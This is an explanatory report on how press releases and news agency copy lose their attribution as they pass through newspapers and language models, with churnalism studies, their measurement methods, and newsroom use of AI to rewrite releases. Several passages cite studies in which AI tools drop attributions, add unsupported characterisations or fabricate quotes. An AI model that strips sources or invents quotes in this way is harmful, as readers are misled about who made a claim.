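# How language models turn official statements into apparently independent news

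## How an official statement reaches a reader through a language model

Police forces, ministries and companies write official statements about their own affairs. Many of these are press releases, which they write for journalists to use. News agencies such as AP and Reuters turn some releases into articles, called agency copy, and sell them to newspapers and broadcasters. Critics use the term churnalism for news made mainly by recycling releases and agency copy, with little or no reporting or checking. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from news articles, and many also look articles up when someone asks a question. The broadcasters' association AIB, in *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, cites Reuters Institute figures showing that 7 percent of online news consumers, and 15 percent of those under 25, used AI assistants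 to get news in 2025.

Source laundering occurs when a statement loses its link to the party that made it somewhere along the chain, so that it reads as independent reporting. The term implies no intent. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, also used the image of laundering for Chinese state media in the text that models learn from. They wrote that the process "severs information and opinion from their source" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*), and they suspected the ordinary way of training models more than any direct effort at manipulation. A laundered statement loses its provenance, the record of who first made it and who passed it on. In a news article, provenance mostly rests on attribution, in words such as "police said". Attribution loss is the change from "X said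 that P" to "P".

### An invented example

In this fictional example, a police officer in Eastmere shoots and wounds a man one Tuesday evening. The force's press office issues a release saying that the man reached for a weapon and an officer fired. A news agency carries the story with the words "police said", and three papers, the Courier, the Herald and the Echo, print the agency's article. No reporter talks to the man, to a bystander or to anyone who has seen a recording. The next day a reader asks a chatbot what happened. It answers that an officer shot a man after he reached for a weapon, and links to all three papers.

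The articles can reach the chatbot through its training data, which is the text a model learns from before anyone uses it. They can also reach it through retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Attribution to the original source can be lost at every step.

| Step | What happens in Eastmere | How the source can drop out |
| --- | --- | --- |
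| Release | The press office writes the account | The release narrates the event without naming the officer who saw the man reach |
| Agency | The agency adds "police said" | The words stand in the third paragraph, and the headline and opening do without them |
| Newspapers | Three papers print the article | An editor cuts the words for length, or puts a staff byline where the agency's name stood |
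| Training data | A developer collects the three pages | The text enters without a label for the police or the agency |
| Retrieval | Software fetches the three pages | It passes on one passage, and "police said" stands in another |
| Answer | The model condenses what it has | "Police said he reached" becomes "he reached" |
| Citations | The chatbot shows three links | The links name the papers, and neither the agency nor the police |

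### Why organisations supply the text and newsrooms take it

The standard name for this trade is the information subsidy, a term the communication scholar Oscar Gandy introduced in 1982. Golitsynskiy (2013) explains in *Computational Methods Applied to Mass Communication Research* that information costs money to produce and newspapers need a steady supply of it. An organisation that wants to reach the public can lower a newspaper's costs by paying for the gathering and writing and handing over the finished product. According to Gandy, the average journalist may manage one "think piece" a week, but two or more routine stories a day with the help of bureaucratic sources. Ketelaars and Sevenans (2020) point out in *It's a Matter of Timing* that if the organisation does the job well, the text already meets journalistic standards and needs little editing.

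Besides reach, the organisation gains a channel that readers take to be impartial, where its message appears more credible than it would on the organisation's own letterhead. Golitsynskiy reviewed three decades of advice in a public relations trade journal and found most of it harmless (typefaces, headlines, how to pitch to an editor). A rarer theme was concealment. One practitioner wrote in 1994 that the true test of a release writer is how well he or she "disguises corporate intent as news". An organisation can also gain from attribution loss without doing anything to cause it. Gandy worried that businesses and government agencies can afford to offer subsidies while groups without resources mostly cannot, so the news carries the positions of businesses and agencies more often.

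Conditions since 1982 have probably strengthened the trade. *Growing Influence of University PR on Science News Coverage* (Vogler and Schäfer, 2020) describes how publishers cut staff and closed science desks while universities enlarged their press offices. Chatbots have given public relations firms a new reason to seek news coverage. According to Semafor's *PR pros have discovered how to influence the chatbots*, these firms have found that local news outlets and trade journals shape chatbot answers about a company far more than a social media campaign does. One firm, MikeWorldWide, prepared a service that promised ongoing "education" of language models about a client's reputation. Because the firms sell this service, they have reason to overstate its effect.

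Editors do not automatically print what they receive. In *No, issuing a press release is not a good way to get media coverage*, Binderkrantz, Jensen and colleagues rarely found a direct link between interest groups' releases and news stories. *Subsidizing the news* (2018) traced about one in ten Dutch newspaper articles to a release but did not find routine copy-pasting.

### Reprinting with credit

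News agencies write copy for other outlets to publish, so a paper that runs it has done nothing improper. A town newspaper cannot send a reporter to every capital. In its brief in *Smith v Palisades News* (2019), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press stressed that smaller newsrooms in particular rely on wire services (the American term for news agencies) for the daily news.

American libel law gives newspapers some protection when they reprint agency reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Everything Old Is New Again, Part MDCCCXI* (2025) quotes a Florida court that held in 1933 that a newspaper does not commit libel merely by repeating a false but apparently authentic dispatch from a reputable agency, unless the paper was negligent or reckless. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Wire Service Defense*, states that recognise this defence usually require that the item came from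 a reputable agency, that the publisher did not know it was false, that nothing in the item itself gave reason for doubt, and that the publisher did not substantially alter it. The fair report privilege may also protect someone who relies on a public official's statement, if they make clear that the statement was their source and use it fairly and accurately, according to the same project's *Defamation Privileges and Defenses*. The Courier could invoke the wire service defence if it reprints the agency's article whole, and the fair report privilege if it keeps "police said". Rewriting the article and cutting those words would weaken its claim to both.

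The reasoning is older than the agencies. In a Pennsylvania case of 1811 that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts, an editor had reprinted a damaging paragraph from another paper. The judge proposed to excuse an innocent republisher who at the time "gave the true source of his information", because the injured man could then sue the person who had made the claim. (The court left the point undecided, since the editor had entered the wrong plea for it.)

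Newsroom rules are stricter than the law. The Associated Press, in *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, requires its reporters to attribute any disputable fact in the same sentence unless the agency witnessed, gathered or confirmed it itself. The Texas Press Association tells beginners that it is almost impossible to over-attribute a police story. Its one exception is a line such as "Police gave this version of what happened", which can cover everything below it.

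Newsrooms often treat a news agency's name as proof that somebody has already checked the story. A former online journalist at The Age, a Melbourne daily, told Johnston and Forde (*The Silent Partner*, 2011) that recycling a press release was a sackable offence there, while recycling copy from Australian Associated Press (AAP) was standard. But AAP's copy could itself be a recycled release. In 2009 a satirical television programme invented a "Levitt Research Institute" with a website, a ten-page report, an executive director and a supposed headquarters that was actually a derelict house. The programme issued a release about a survey that had never taken place, and AAP ran it. Newspaper websites across Australia carried the story in almost the same form, and so did ABC radio and 32 other stations.

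A more typical case from the same study began with an online poll by a diamond-grading company. In the poll, 70 percent of consumers said they felt "ripped off" when they bought diamonds, and the resulting story steered readers towards independent appraisers. The Australian Press Council found that AAP and two news sites should have questioned the poll's method and the company's motives. The Sydney Morning Herald replied that it had taken the agency's article at face value and lacked the resources to check all the copy that AAP sent.

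### From the printed page to the chatbot's answer

Training starts with a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that came next become slightly more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual token xₜ.

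That sum has no term for who made a claim, so "The man reached for a weapon" counts the same in an eyewitness report as in a reprinted police release. A model can still learn that the claim came from the police if "police said" appears beside it, because the model trains on those words too. If all three papers cut them, the model has nothing to learn the link from. The finished parameters also don't contain a list of documents, so a chatbot that answers from training alone can't look up the source.

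A chatbot with retrieval turns the reader's question into a search query, a search engine ranks the results, and software copies text from some of them into the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer from that input and from what it learned in training. The software often copies only passages of an article, which causes a problem for the exception that the Texas Press Association allows. A framing line at the top of an article can cover ten paragraphs for someone who reads from the beginning, but a passage that starts at the fourth paragraph doesn't include that line.

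A language model may omit an attribution even when the text it receives includes one. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three AI tools a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy. The tools added characterisations that the documents did not support and turned attributed opinions into general statements. Most of the errors involved no invented names or numbers.

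The links under an answer do not fix this, because a citation points to the page that supposedly supports a sentence, while an attribution names the party whose claim it is. If an answer says "The man reached for a weapon" and links to the Courier, the link may be correct, since the Courier did print the sentence, but the reader isn't told that the claim came from the police. Adding "police said" would attribute the claim, with or without a link. Computer scientists blur the terms somewhat by using "attribution" for the connection between generated text and its evidence, though *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of that research, classifies attribution approaches separately from the form of the citations. Plentiful links are also poor evidence of quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) told six models to cite their sources and found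 that how often a model did so predicted neither its accuracy nor how well evidence supported its answers.

### Wording, derivation, gathering and truth

How much the three Eastmere papers add to the police account depends on four properties that people easily run together.

Similar wording is the easiest to measure because it requires only the two texts. Golitsynskiy matched releases to articles by searching for long verbatim overlaps, and warned that the method misses whatever a journalist has paraphrased. It can also suggest copying where there was none. Two reporters who quote the same answer from a witness in court will print identical sentences without having read each other's articles.

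A report that came from another report is still derived from it, even if the wording has changed. In 2010 the Australian charity FebFast announced that many Australians would rather give up sex, their car or their friends than alcohol for a month. Johnston and Forde showed that the news agency AAP dropped the "many", and that papers from India to Serbia ran versions of its story. Britain's Daily Star reworded it, added a sentence from an Australian in London and credited its own reporter. None of the foreign sites credited AAP. Different speakers can also hide a common origin. Golitsynskiy came across a corporation that wrote statements and got elected officials to repeat them, and the media then reported them as regular news.

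Whether reporters gathered their information separately should be judged claim by claim. If the Herald reprints the agency's article and also interviews a shopkeeper who watched the shooting, it is an independent source only for what the shopkeeper saw. If the Herald and the Echo each telephone the police press officer, their reports corroborate that the police gave this account, but the police are still the only source for whether the man reached for a weapon. Reprints add even less, but *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that some models count them as several sources.

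None of these shows that a statement is true. The Levitt survey was false in every outlet that ran it, and the Eastmere police may be right even if there is no other witness. Official statements are often accurate, and press officers can be competent sources, as Vogler and Schäfer note. In the FebFast case, the charity reported reasonably well that one drinker in five would sooner have given up sex than alcohol, and that 12 percent would sooner have given up their friends, while the serious exaggeration came from the agency.

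So the harm in Eastmere occurs even if the release is true. The chatbot's reader can't see that the account comes from an interested party, and mistakes one press office's account for the findings of three newsrooms. A reader who sees "police said" knows that the account comes from the police, whose officer fired, can look for the wounded man's version, and knows whom to hold responsible if a recording later contradicts the account.

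## How much news is copied from press releases and news agencies

The three Eastmere papers printed an agency's article, which the agency had drawn from a press release. Real newspapers also print agency copy and use press releases, and researchers have measured how often for decades. Their estimates for agency copy range from 12 percent of one newspaper's articles to 96 percent of one website's breaking news. For press releases, the estimates range from 0.05 percent of the text to 19 percent of the stories. Much of the variation comes from what each team chose to count.

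### Tracing stories by hand

The best-known figures come from a Cardiff University study, *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, by Lewis, Williams and colleagues. They examined all 2,207 domestic news items that the Guardian, the Independent, the Times, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail published in two weeks of spring 2006, along with 402 television and radio items. They chose the "top end" of British journalism because they expected the least recycling there. For each item, they searched for agency copy, earlier stories in other media and public relations (PR) material, then judged whether the item came wholly, mainly, partly or hardly at all from what they had found.

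Thirty percent of the newspaper items repeated copy from agencies or other media almost directly, and another 19 percent relied largely on it. In a separate coding, 10 percent of the items came wholly from PR material and 9 percent came mainly from it. An item can count in both codings, because the agency copy it uses may itself be a rewritten press release. Of the 259 press and broadcast stories that seemed to come wholly from PR, 47 percent also closely matched agency copy.

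The PR figure is probably too low. Another 13 percent of newspaper items looked like PR, but the researchers could not find a release behind them, and some publicity leaves no release to find. The publicist Mark Borkowski told them that he preferred emailing chosen journalists to "blanket mailing". The agency figure could be too high, since a reporter who works from the same release as the agency will write a similar story without reading the agency's version. Lewis and colleagues thought this unlikely, because most journalists look at agency copy on their subject, often before anything else.

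Government supplied 21 percent of the PR material that reached the newspapers, and public bodies such as police forces, hospitals and universities supplied another 23 percent. Businesses supplied 38 percent. Much of the public bodies' share came from crime stories on which the police had issued a statement. A Times report on two brothers killed in a gang attack relied largely on the Metropolitan Police's description of the crime. Another Times report, on a soldier awarded the George Cross, repeated a Ministry of Defence release almost word for word.

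### Where "80 percent" and "12 percent" come from

Nick Davies, the journalist who had recruited the Cardiff team, made the results famous in his 2008 book *Flat Earth News*. People who say that 80 percent of British news is churnalism are usually adding up four rows of the team's combined coding:

| Source of the newspaper item | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Wholly PR, agencies or other media | 38% |
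| Mainly PR, agencies or other media | 22% |
| A mix of these and other information | 13% |
| Mainly other information | 7% |
| Entirely other information | 12% |
| Unclear | 8% |

The sum therefore includes items that were mostly the reporter's own material. Sixty percent of items came wholly or mainly from ready-made copy.

The researchers found no ready-made copy in 12 percent of the items. The London Review of Books, in its review of *Flat Earth News*, called the other 88 percent churnalism, but that figure includes the 8 percent that the researchers could not classify. Johnston and Forde later repeated the 88 percent as the share of stories made up of PR and agency copy.

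Lewis and colleagues reported a second 12 percent figure, which has added to the confusion. Among stories that rested on a specific factual claim, they found thorough corroboration in 12 percent and none in 70 percent. Only 112 stories, about one in twenty, were of this kind, yet the London Review of Books concluded that "only 12 per cent of key facts are checked". The researchers could see only the checking that appeared in print, so a reporter who rang a second source, got the same answer and didn't mention the call would have counted as not checking.

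Critics at the time objected to grouping news agencies with publicists. Monck (2008), in *Arguing against Nick Davies*, wrote that the real filler in newspapers was agency copy and that the big agencies were among the most scrupulously regulated news providers. A Daily Mail spokesman told Press Gazette that supplying copy "is what the agencies are for". Both objections are fair against anyone who quotes the 80 percent figure as a measure of PR, but weaker against the Cardiff study, which reported agency copy and PR separately and showed that a good deal of PR reaches newspapers through agency copy.

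### Matching by vocabulary

For *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (2018), Boumans, Trilling and colleagues wrote software to compare all 119,452 items that the Dutch agency ANP issued in 2014 with 247,161 news articles. The articles came from the print and online editions of de Volkskrant, De Telegraaf and the free paper Metro, and from the website Nu.nl.

The software drops very common words and turns each text into a list of weights, one for each remaining word. A word weighs more if it occurs often in the text and less if it occurs in many other texts. The similarity of texts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

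cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 0 if two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions, in any order. Suppose the Eastmere agency writes "Police said the man reached for a weapon and an officer fired", and the Courier prints "The man reached for a weapon before an officer fired". Without the common words, the agency's sentence has seven words and the Courier's has five, all of which also appear in the agency's. If every word has the same weight, the cosine is 5/√(7 × 5), or about 0.85. If the Courier had instead written "The suspect went for a gun and police opened fire", the only remaining shared word would be "police", and the score would be about 0.15.

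Boumans and colleagues counted an article as initiated by the agency if its similarity score was at least 0.65 against an ANP item from the same day or the two days before. They had checked hundreds of pairs by eye, and most of the content was identical in pairs above that threshold. By this test, the agency initiated 48.4 percent of all the articles. Among print editions, the share was 12 percent in the Telegraaf, 16 percent in the Volkskrant and 48 percent in Metro. At Nu.nl it was 75 percent. The average was 68 percent for online titles and 23 percent for print titles.

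A second measure, the churnalism index, shows how much an article changed the agency's wording. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters that turns one text into another. Shortening a text adds no information, so the index ignores cuts:

index = 1 − [lev(a, b) − (Lₐ − L_b)] / L_b

Here a is the agency's text, b is the article, and Lₐ and L_b are their lengths. If an editor cuts 1,000 characters from a 3,000-character text and replaces 200 of the remaining characters, the distance is 1,200 and the index is 1 − 200/2,000, or 0.9. An article that only shortens the original scores 1.

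Agency-based articles averaged a similarity score of 0.87 online, which typically meant a shortened text with one or two words changed, and 0.74 in print. Nu.nl took most of its stories from ANP and depended on the agency more than any other title, but it rewrote the stories more than its competitors did and scored only 0.72.

### Matching by word sequences

Cosine similarity compares whole articles, so it can miss a few borrowed sentences in a long piece. In *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, Nicholls (2019) instead split each article into every run of five and seven consecutive words, and looked up each run in an index of all the others. The study covered about 162,000 articles that leading American and British news sites published in one month of 2017, about 125,000 items from four news agencies, and nearly 25,000 releases from the distributor PR Newswire.

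The Eastmere sentences show how much the length of the run matters. The Courier's ten words contain six runs of five words:

- the man reached for a
- man reached for a weapon
- reached for a weapon before
- for a weapon before an
- a weapon before an officer
- weapon before an officer fired

The first two of the Courier's six five-word runs also occur in the agency's sentence, so a third of them match. None of its four seven-word runs match, because the longest stretch the sentences share, "the man reached for a weapon", has six words. Changing "and" to "before" was enough to hide the copying from the seven-word test. The five-word test catches more lightly edited copying but also picks up more coincidences, and Nicholls recommended seven words.

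Even seven-word sequences can match by accident. "In the early hours of the morning" appears in unrelated stories, and the Associated Press copyright notice appeared in more than 17,000 articles. Nicholls therefore advised ignoring sequences that occur 50 times or more, and treated an article as original if less than 5 percent of it overlapped with others.

By this count, 70.1 percent of the text was original and 27.3 percent came from agencies. Shared quotations made up 1.4 percent, and another 1.1 percent was overlap between news sites that he could not explain. Text from PR Newswire made up 0.05 percent. Of the 13.2 million distinct seven-word sequences in the releases, about 33,000 appeared on the news sites, and 14,000 of those had also gone out through an agency.

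The 1.1 percent figure underestimates how often news sites take stories from one another. Nicholls read a sample of matching pairs and found that stories clearly taken from another publisher kept the same sources and quotations, but the rest was reworded so much that he could hardly tell any remaining similarity from coincidence. When passers-by lifted a car off a boy in Leicester, the Mirror credited its video and eyewitness quotes to the Leicester Mercury, a local paper with the same owner. The Sun had run a similar story slightly earlier that looked like its own work, but Nicholls thought it had probably used the Mercury too. Automatic rewriting makes copying even harder to detect, because text matching largely fails on articles that an AI has reworded.

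### How often papers credit the agency

In the Cardiff sample, 72 percent of newspaper items carried a named journalist's byline and only 1 percent credited an agency. The Daily Mail often put "Daily Mail Reporter" on agency stories. The former Age journalist told Johnston and Forde that he might add an interview or a single fact to an agency story, and "as long as I had contributed something, I got the byline".

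Dutch outlets were mostly more open about using agency copy. Boumans and colleagues found that Nu.nl credited ANP in 96 percent of its agency-based articles and the Volkskrant's website in 95 percent, against 70 percent in the printed Volkskrant. De Telegraaf never credited it, in print or online. Nicholls also found that sites mostly gave credit when they had used a lot of agency text. Three quarters of uncredited articles contained 1 percent agency text or less, but one in ten contained more than 13 percent.

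Part of the contrast with Cardiff probably comes from the difference between online and print publishing. Mail Online and the Washington Post publish many stories straight from the agencies, with the agency's name attached, while print editors have reason to trim the credit. But the Telegraaf credited no agencies either online or in print, which looks like house policy.

These studies counted agency credits and bylines, and did not measure how often words such as "police said" survive the trip.

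### Why the estimates differ

| Study | News examined | What it counted | From agencies | From press releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis and colleagues | Five British papers, 2006 | Items wholly or mainly derived, judged by hand | 49% (with other media) | 19% |
| Boumans and colleagues | Dutch print and online, 2014 | Articles with a cosine of 0.65 or more | 48% | Not counted |
| Nicholls | American and British sites, 2017 | Share of text in matching word runs | 27% | 0.05% |

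The similarity between the Cardiff and Dutch agency figures is partly a coincidence, because the Cardiff figure covers only printed newspapers, while the Dutch one combines newspapers that used little agency copy with websites that used a great deal. According to Nicholls, Scholten and Ruigrok (2009) traced about 25 percent of Dutch newspaper stories from 2006 to 2008 at least partly to ANP. Boumans and colleagues found a similar share, 23 percent, for print in 2014. The higher Dutch total for 2014 therefore need not mean that newspapers had begun to copy more.

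The type of page matters just as much. Johnston and Forde examined 741 items in the online "Breaking News" sections of two Australian papers. At The Age, 96 percent of the items came from two agencies, AAP and Agence France-Presse, with no staff input. That figure doesn't represent the whole paper, because the section exists to pass on agency copy.

Some studies measure how much of the text is copied, while others count the articles that contain copied material, so their results can't be compared directly. Nicholls reports that Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2015) found on average 39 percent of the text in French news stories to be unoriginal, while Saridou, Spyridou and Veglis (2017) found that 56 percent of Greek articles contained at least 40 percent unoriginal material. These figures don't show which country's news contains more copying. *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (Šķestere, 2025) gives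 the Greek result as 40 percent of articles relying on agency copy, apparently mistaking the 40 percent threshold for the share of articles.

Her own study of Latvia shows how the choice of threshold affects what counts as copying. She used the Dutch method on 1,318 online articles about a reform of local government, but counted an article as agency-initiated if its cosine similarity to an agency item was at least 0.5. By that measure, 47 percent were agency-initiated. Her manual check had shown that pairs above 0.5 concerned the same event, and that pairs above 0.6 were often partial copies. Articles written independently by two reporters at the same council meeting could therefore meet the 0.5 threshold. She also found that 37 percent of the articles were nearly identical in wording to an item from LETA, Latvia's only national agency, which is better evidence of copying.

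Press releases raise a different problem, because no archive holds them all. Nicholls searched one commercial distributor, PR Newswire, which would not include a statement that a police force emailed directly to the local paper. He quotes the head of a small PR agency as saying "we never, ever, send press releases out any more", because the agency now puts the news copy in the email itself. The Dutch study that traced about one in ten newspaper articles to a release had collected its releases directly from the organisations. Nicholls accepted that this difference in sources could explain the gap between the two studies' results, and concluded only that news sites made little use of what PR Newswire sends out.

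Finally, researchers mean different things by copying. Boumans and colleagues report that only one of 6,147 agency articles and three of 19,985 newspaper articles were outright replicas of the same Dutch releases. In Latvia, about a quarter of LETA's items on the reform resembled a press release, and about 3 percent copied one word for word. The Cardiff category "all from PR" included a Telegraph story about a publicity stunt in Parliament Square, although the reporter had presumably written the sentences himself. All three results are consistent with journalists often taking the facts and quotes of a release and usually changing the words. An older Australian count does not fit this pattern. According to Johnston and Forde, a government reform commission found in 1993 that 279 government releases had led to 220 news stories that were "reproduced virtually unchanged".

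### Newer counts, and police news

Ponsford and Davis (2022), in *Churnalism 2022*, repeated the exercise on a small scale for Press Gazette, a trade publication. They took the first 100 stories that each of Britain's six biggest commercial news sites published on one June morning, and judged whether each story showed "some journalistic endeavour". The Guardian had 84 original stories and the Independent 26. Five stories at the Guardian, six at the Sun and ten at the Manchester Evening News were based on press releases. The Sun took more stories from Instagram (14) than from press releases. Ponsford and Davis thought that PR and agencies had, if anything, less influence than in 2008, and that social media had filled the gap. The Sun reasonably objected that a sample from one morning missed the afternoon, when it publishes most of its original work.

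*Copies Are Not Confirmations* linked 18.9 percent of the English-language articles it sampled from the CC-News collection to a near-copy at another outlet. News agencies also borrow from each other. *Rewrite the News* (2026) traced sentences from foreign agencies into articles by the Slovenian agency STA, mostly in the middle, where a comparison of opening paragraphs would miss them. *Reusing the News* (Yanich and Bagozzi, 2025) counted two American local television stations as duplicating each other if at least half of their news content matched exactly. Four station groups controlled more than half of the duplicating pairs, according to the University of Delaware.

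The best evidence of change over time comes from British local papers. *The hollowing out of local newspapers* (Bisiani, Gulyas and colleagues, 2026) followed 27 titles owned by the publisher Reach in 2019, 2022 and 2025. The share of original content fell from 79.7 to 56.5 percent, according to King's College London's *Newspapers at risk of becoming 'zombie' titles as local content disappears* (2026). The study counted an article as original if the paper did not share it with its sister titles. A police release that only one paper printed would therefore presumably count as original, so the decline is better evidence of central production than of reliance on official statements.

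None of these newer studies measures how often local papers reprint what the police send them, but there are reasons to expect that they do so more often than national papers. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) cites research showing that poorly resourced weeklies resist PR less well than dailies with specialist reporters. The police also often control the first information about a crime. Richter (2026) describes a University at Buffalo study of how the decline of local newspapers affects police agencies' accountability and the crime data they report. Joshua Khavis, one of the researchers, argues that officials who misreport have less to fear where no local paper watches them. His argument is about a lack of scrutiny and doesn't establish how many crime stories are reworded releases.

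### Which findings are firm

News outlets clearly make heavy use of agency copy. Researchers found this in several countries, using different definitions and checking by hand, by vocabulary and by word sequence. Dutch news sites used far more agency copy than Dutch newspapers did, often almost unchanged. In Latvia, the editor-in-chief of the news agency LETA told Šķestere that "we will not ask all parties for their opinion on some issue". LETA publishes statements one at a time and expects its customers to combine them into a fuller account. A site that reprints a single item skips that step, even if it credits the agency properly.

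A reasonable estimate is that a tenth to a fifth of newspaper stories draw on press releases, though this rests on one Dutch and one British study and would be higher if it included stories whose PR origin is hidden. National newspapers seem to reprint releases word for word much less often. Some newspapers conceal their use of news agencies, but others clearly don't.

Little direct evidence supports the popular belief that churnalism keeps growing. The Cardiff report, subtitled "Tracking the changes over 20 years", tracked staff and page numbers over that period but measured recycling only in 2006. British national papers grew from an average of 14.6 editorial pages in 1985 to 41 in 2006 with roughly the same number of journalists, which makes an increase in recycling likely. The Reach study did repeat its measurement, but it measured sharing between sister papers.

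Reporters were turning press releases into articles before newsrooms used language models to do it, which limits what can be blamed on AI. The fair comparison is between a newsroom's output with a language model and its earlier output, measured by the same test. Police news has almost no baseline for this comparison. The closest is the Cardiff count from 2006, which put police forces in the same category as hospitals and universities.

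## How newsrooms and automated sites use AI to turn press releases into articles

Newsquest, which publishes local newspapers from about 50 newsrooms around Britain, employs what it calls AI-assisted reporters to turn press releases into articles with a language model. According to Maher, in *How Newsquest and its seven AI-assisted reporters are using ChatGPT*, the company appointed the first in June 2023, at the Hexham Courant, and had published "thousands" of AI-assisted articles by the time it had seven. It had 36 by about early 2025, according to a later article by Maher, *Newsquest now employing 36 'AI-assisted reporters'*. That count is well over a year old, so the number may now be quite different. *The AI-Assisted Reporter*, an award case study from AOP, a British publishers' association, put Newsquest's staff at more than 600 journalists in total.

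### From release to byline

A reporter pastes a press release into Newsquest's publishing software, which produces a finished story. The reporter then has to check the story's facts and quotes.

A reporter who has only the release to check the story against can spot a wrong date or a quote that the model made up, but not a mistake in the release itself. Suppose the Courier worked this way in Eastmere. The man reaches for a weapon in both the release and the draft, so the draft passes. The Courier adds a staff byline, and its readers have no sign that a press office supplied the account and a model wrote it up. Papers that rewrote releases by hand had the same problem. Using a model lowers the cost of rewriting, but the model may drop details and qualifications.

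*Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) identified journalists from two other news organisations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and matched the drafts to articles that appeared online. At one organisation, 83 of the 137 texts that journalists gave the model came from outside the newsroom, including 30 press releases. At the other, 21 of 45 came from outside, including 4 press releases. The other outside texts included articles from other outlets, official reports, event listings and social media posts.

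To see how much the journalists edited, the researchers compared drafts with published articles using a measure called ROUGE-L. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, the usual formula is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. The median was 0.62, which Brigham and colleagues took as a sign of limited editing. That seems fair for whole articles, but the score doesn't show which words an editor changed. Suppose the model's draft in Eastmere reads "Police said the man reached for a weapon and an officer fired", and the Courier prints "The man reached for a weapon before an officer fired". This very light edit removes the attribution to police, but the score is still 18/22, or about 0.82, because the texts have 12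 and 10 words and share nine in the same order.

A draft made from a press release also starts with the release's angle and sources, and journalists who cover a release critically tend to change both. In *Do LLMs Plan Like Human Writers?*, Spangher and colleagues (2024) collected 250,000 press releases and 650,000 news articles about them, and developed a way to identify articles that challenged a release or put it in context. Those articles took more creative angles and used more sources. They then had language models suggest angles and sources for the same releases. The models' suggestions matched the journalists' angles more closely than their sources, and were less creative than the journalists' choices on both.

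Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well suggest better sources when asked. But a newsroom that asks only for a rewrite gets the release's own sources back, however good the model is.

### Whether it frees reporters for other work

Publishers argue that the rewriting had to happen anyway and that a model lets reporters leave their desks. Toby Granville, Newsquest's editorial development director, said it lets the rest of the newsroom be out "knocking on doors". The company's chief executive gave an example from September 2023, when somebody felled the famous tree at Sycamore Gap, near Hexham. He said the AI-assisted reporter could "pretty much hold the fort" and fill the paper for a week while a colleague went out to investigate and shoot video.

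Granville's second reason, which fits less well with the first, was that the papers have "a lot more space to fill" because they carry so few adverts. Some of the time saved on each release may therefore go into printing more releases.

In Cleveland, the editor Chris Quinn set up an "AI rewrite desk". Leila Atassi, who oversees it, told Columbia Journalism Review that reporters were producing as many stories a week as before and had gained an extra day for reporting in the field. The American Press Institute objected that Quinn had not explained to readers how AI improves the journalism. The idea has spread to other American publishers. Staff at the newspaper chain McClatchy came across job listings for an "AI-assisted reporter", according to another Columbia Journalism Review article.

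These schemes plausibly save time, since a model can rewrite a release in seconds. The claim that reporters spend the saved time on original reporting rests on the word of the people who run the schemes. A count of original stories before and after a scheme began would be much better evidence than a manager's estimate of the days saved.

### AI text in American newspapers

The broadest measurement comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text, classed 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1 percent.

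Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, so its error rate needs checking. They ran it on 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged five, or 0.1 percent. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 news articles, but it flagged about 17,000. A competing detector, GPTZero, gave the same result for 98 percent of a sample that Pangram had classed as human, but for only 78 percent of a sample it had classed as AI. The exact share of AI articles is therefore uncertain, though false alarms can hardly account for most of those flagged.

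Papers with a circulation below 100,000 used AI in 9.3 percent of their articles, compared with 1.7 percent at larger papers. Articles on crime, law and justice, where police statements matter most, had one of the lower rates of AI use, at 5.2 percent.

Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and two prohibited it. New Zealand's newsrooms also leave some of their AI use undisclosed, according to AUT's *AI-assisted news common in NZ* (2026).

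A detector can classify text as AI-generated, but it can't identify who used the model. If a council's press officer writes a release with ChatGPT and a paper prints it word for word, Pangram should flag the article even though nobody at the paper used AI. The paper couldn't have disclosed the AI use if it didn't know about it. Russell and colleagues found a similar case in the Calexico Chronicle, a local paper in California. Pangram classed an article about a grant for school grounds as human-written, but a quotation in it, on "healthier, more sustainable learning environments", looked AI-generated. The researchers thought the reporter had probably received it that way. Because the study didn't trace where the content came from, the 9.1 percent can't be read as the share of articles that newsrooms made from releases with AI.

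It did check some of the content by hand, and found at least one false or made-up claim in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated, compared with 5 of 100 classed as human. Typical errors were fabricated quotes and wrong statistics or dates.

### The prosecutor who was not charged

Some sites leave out the human check. CNN's *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles* (2024) reported that Hoodline, a network of local news sites in the United States, ran articles under fake bylines. Hoodline said in its disclaimer that a team working with "carefully tailored AI tools" may share one pen name or "persona".

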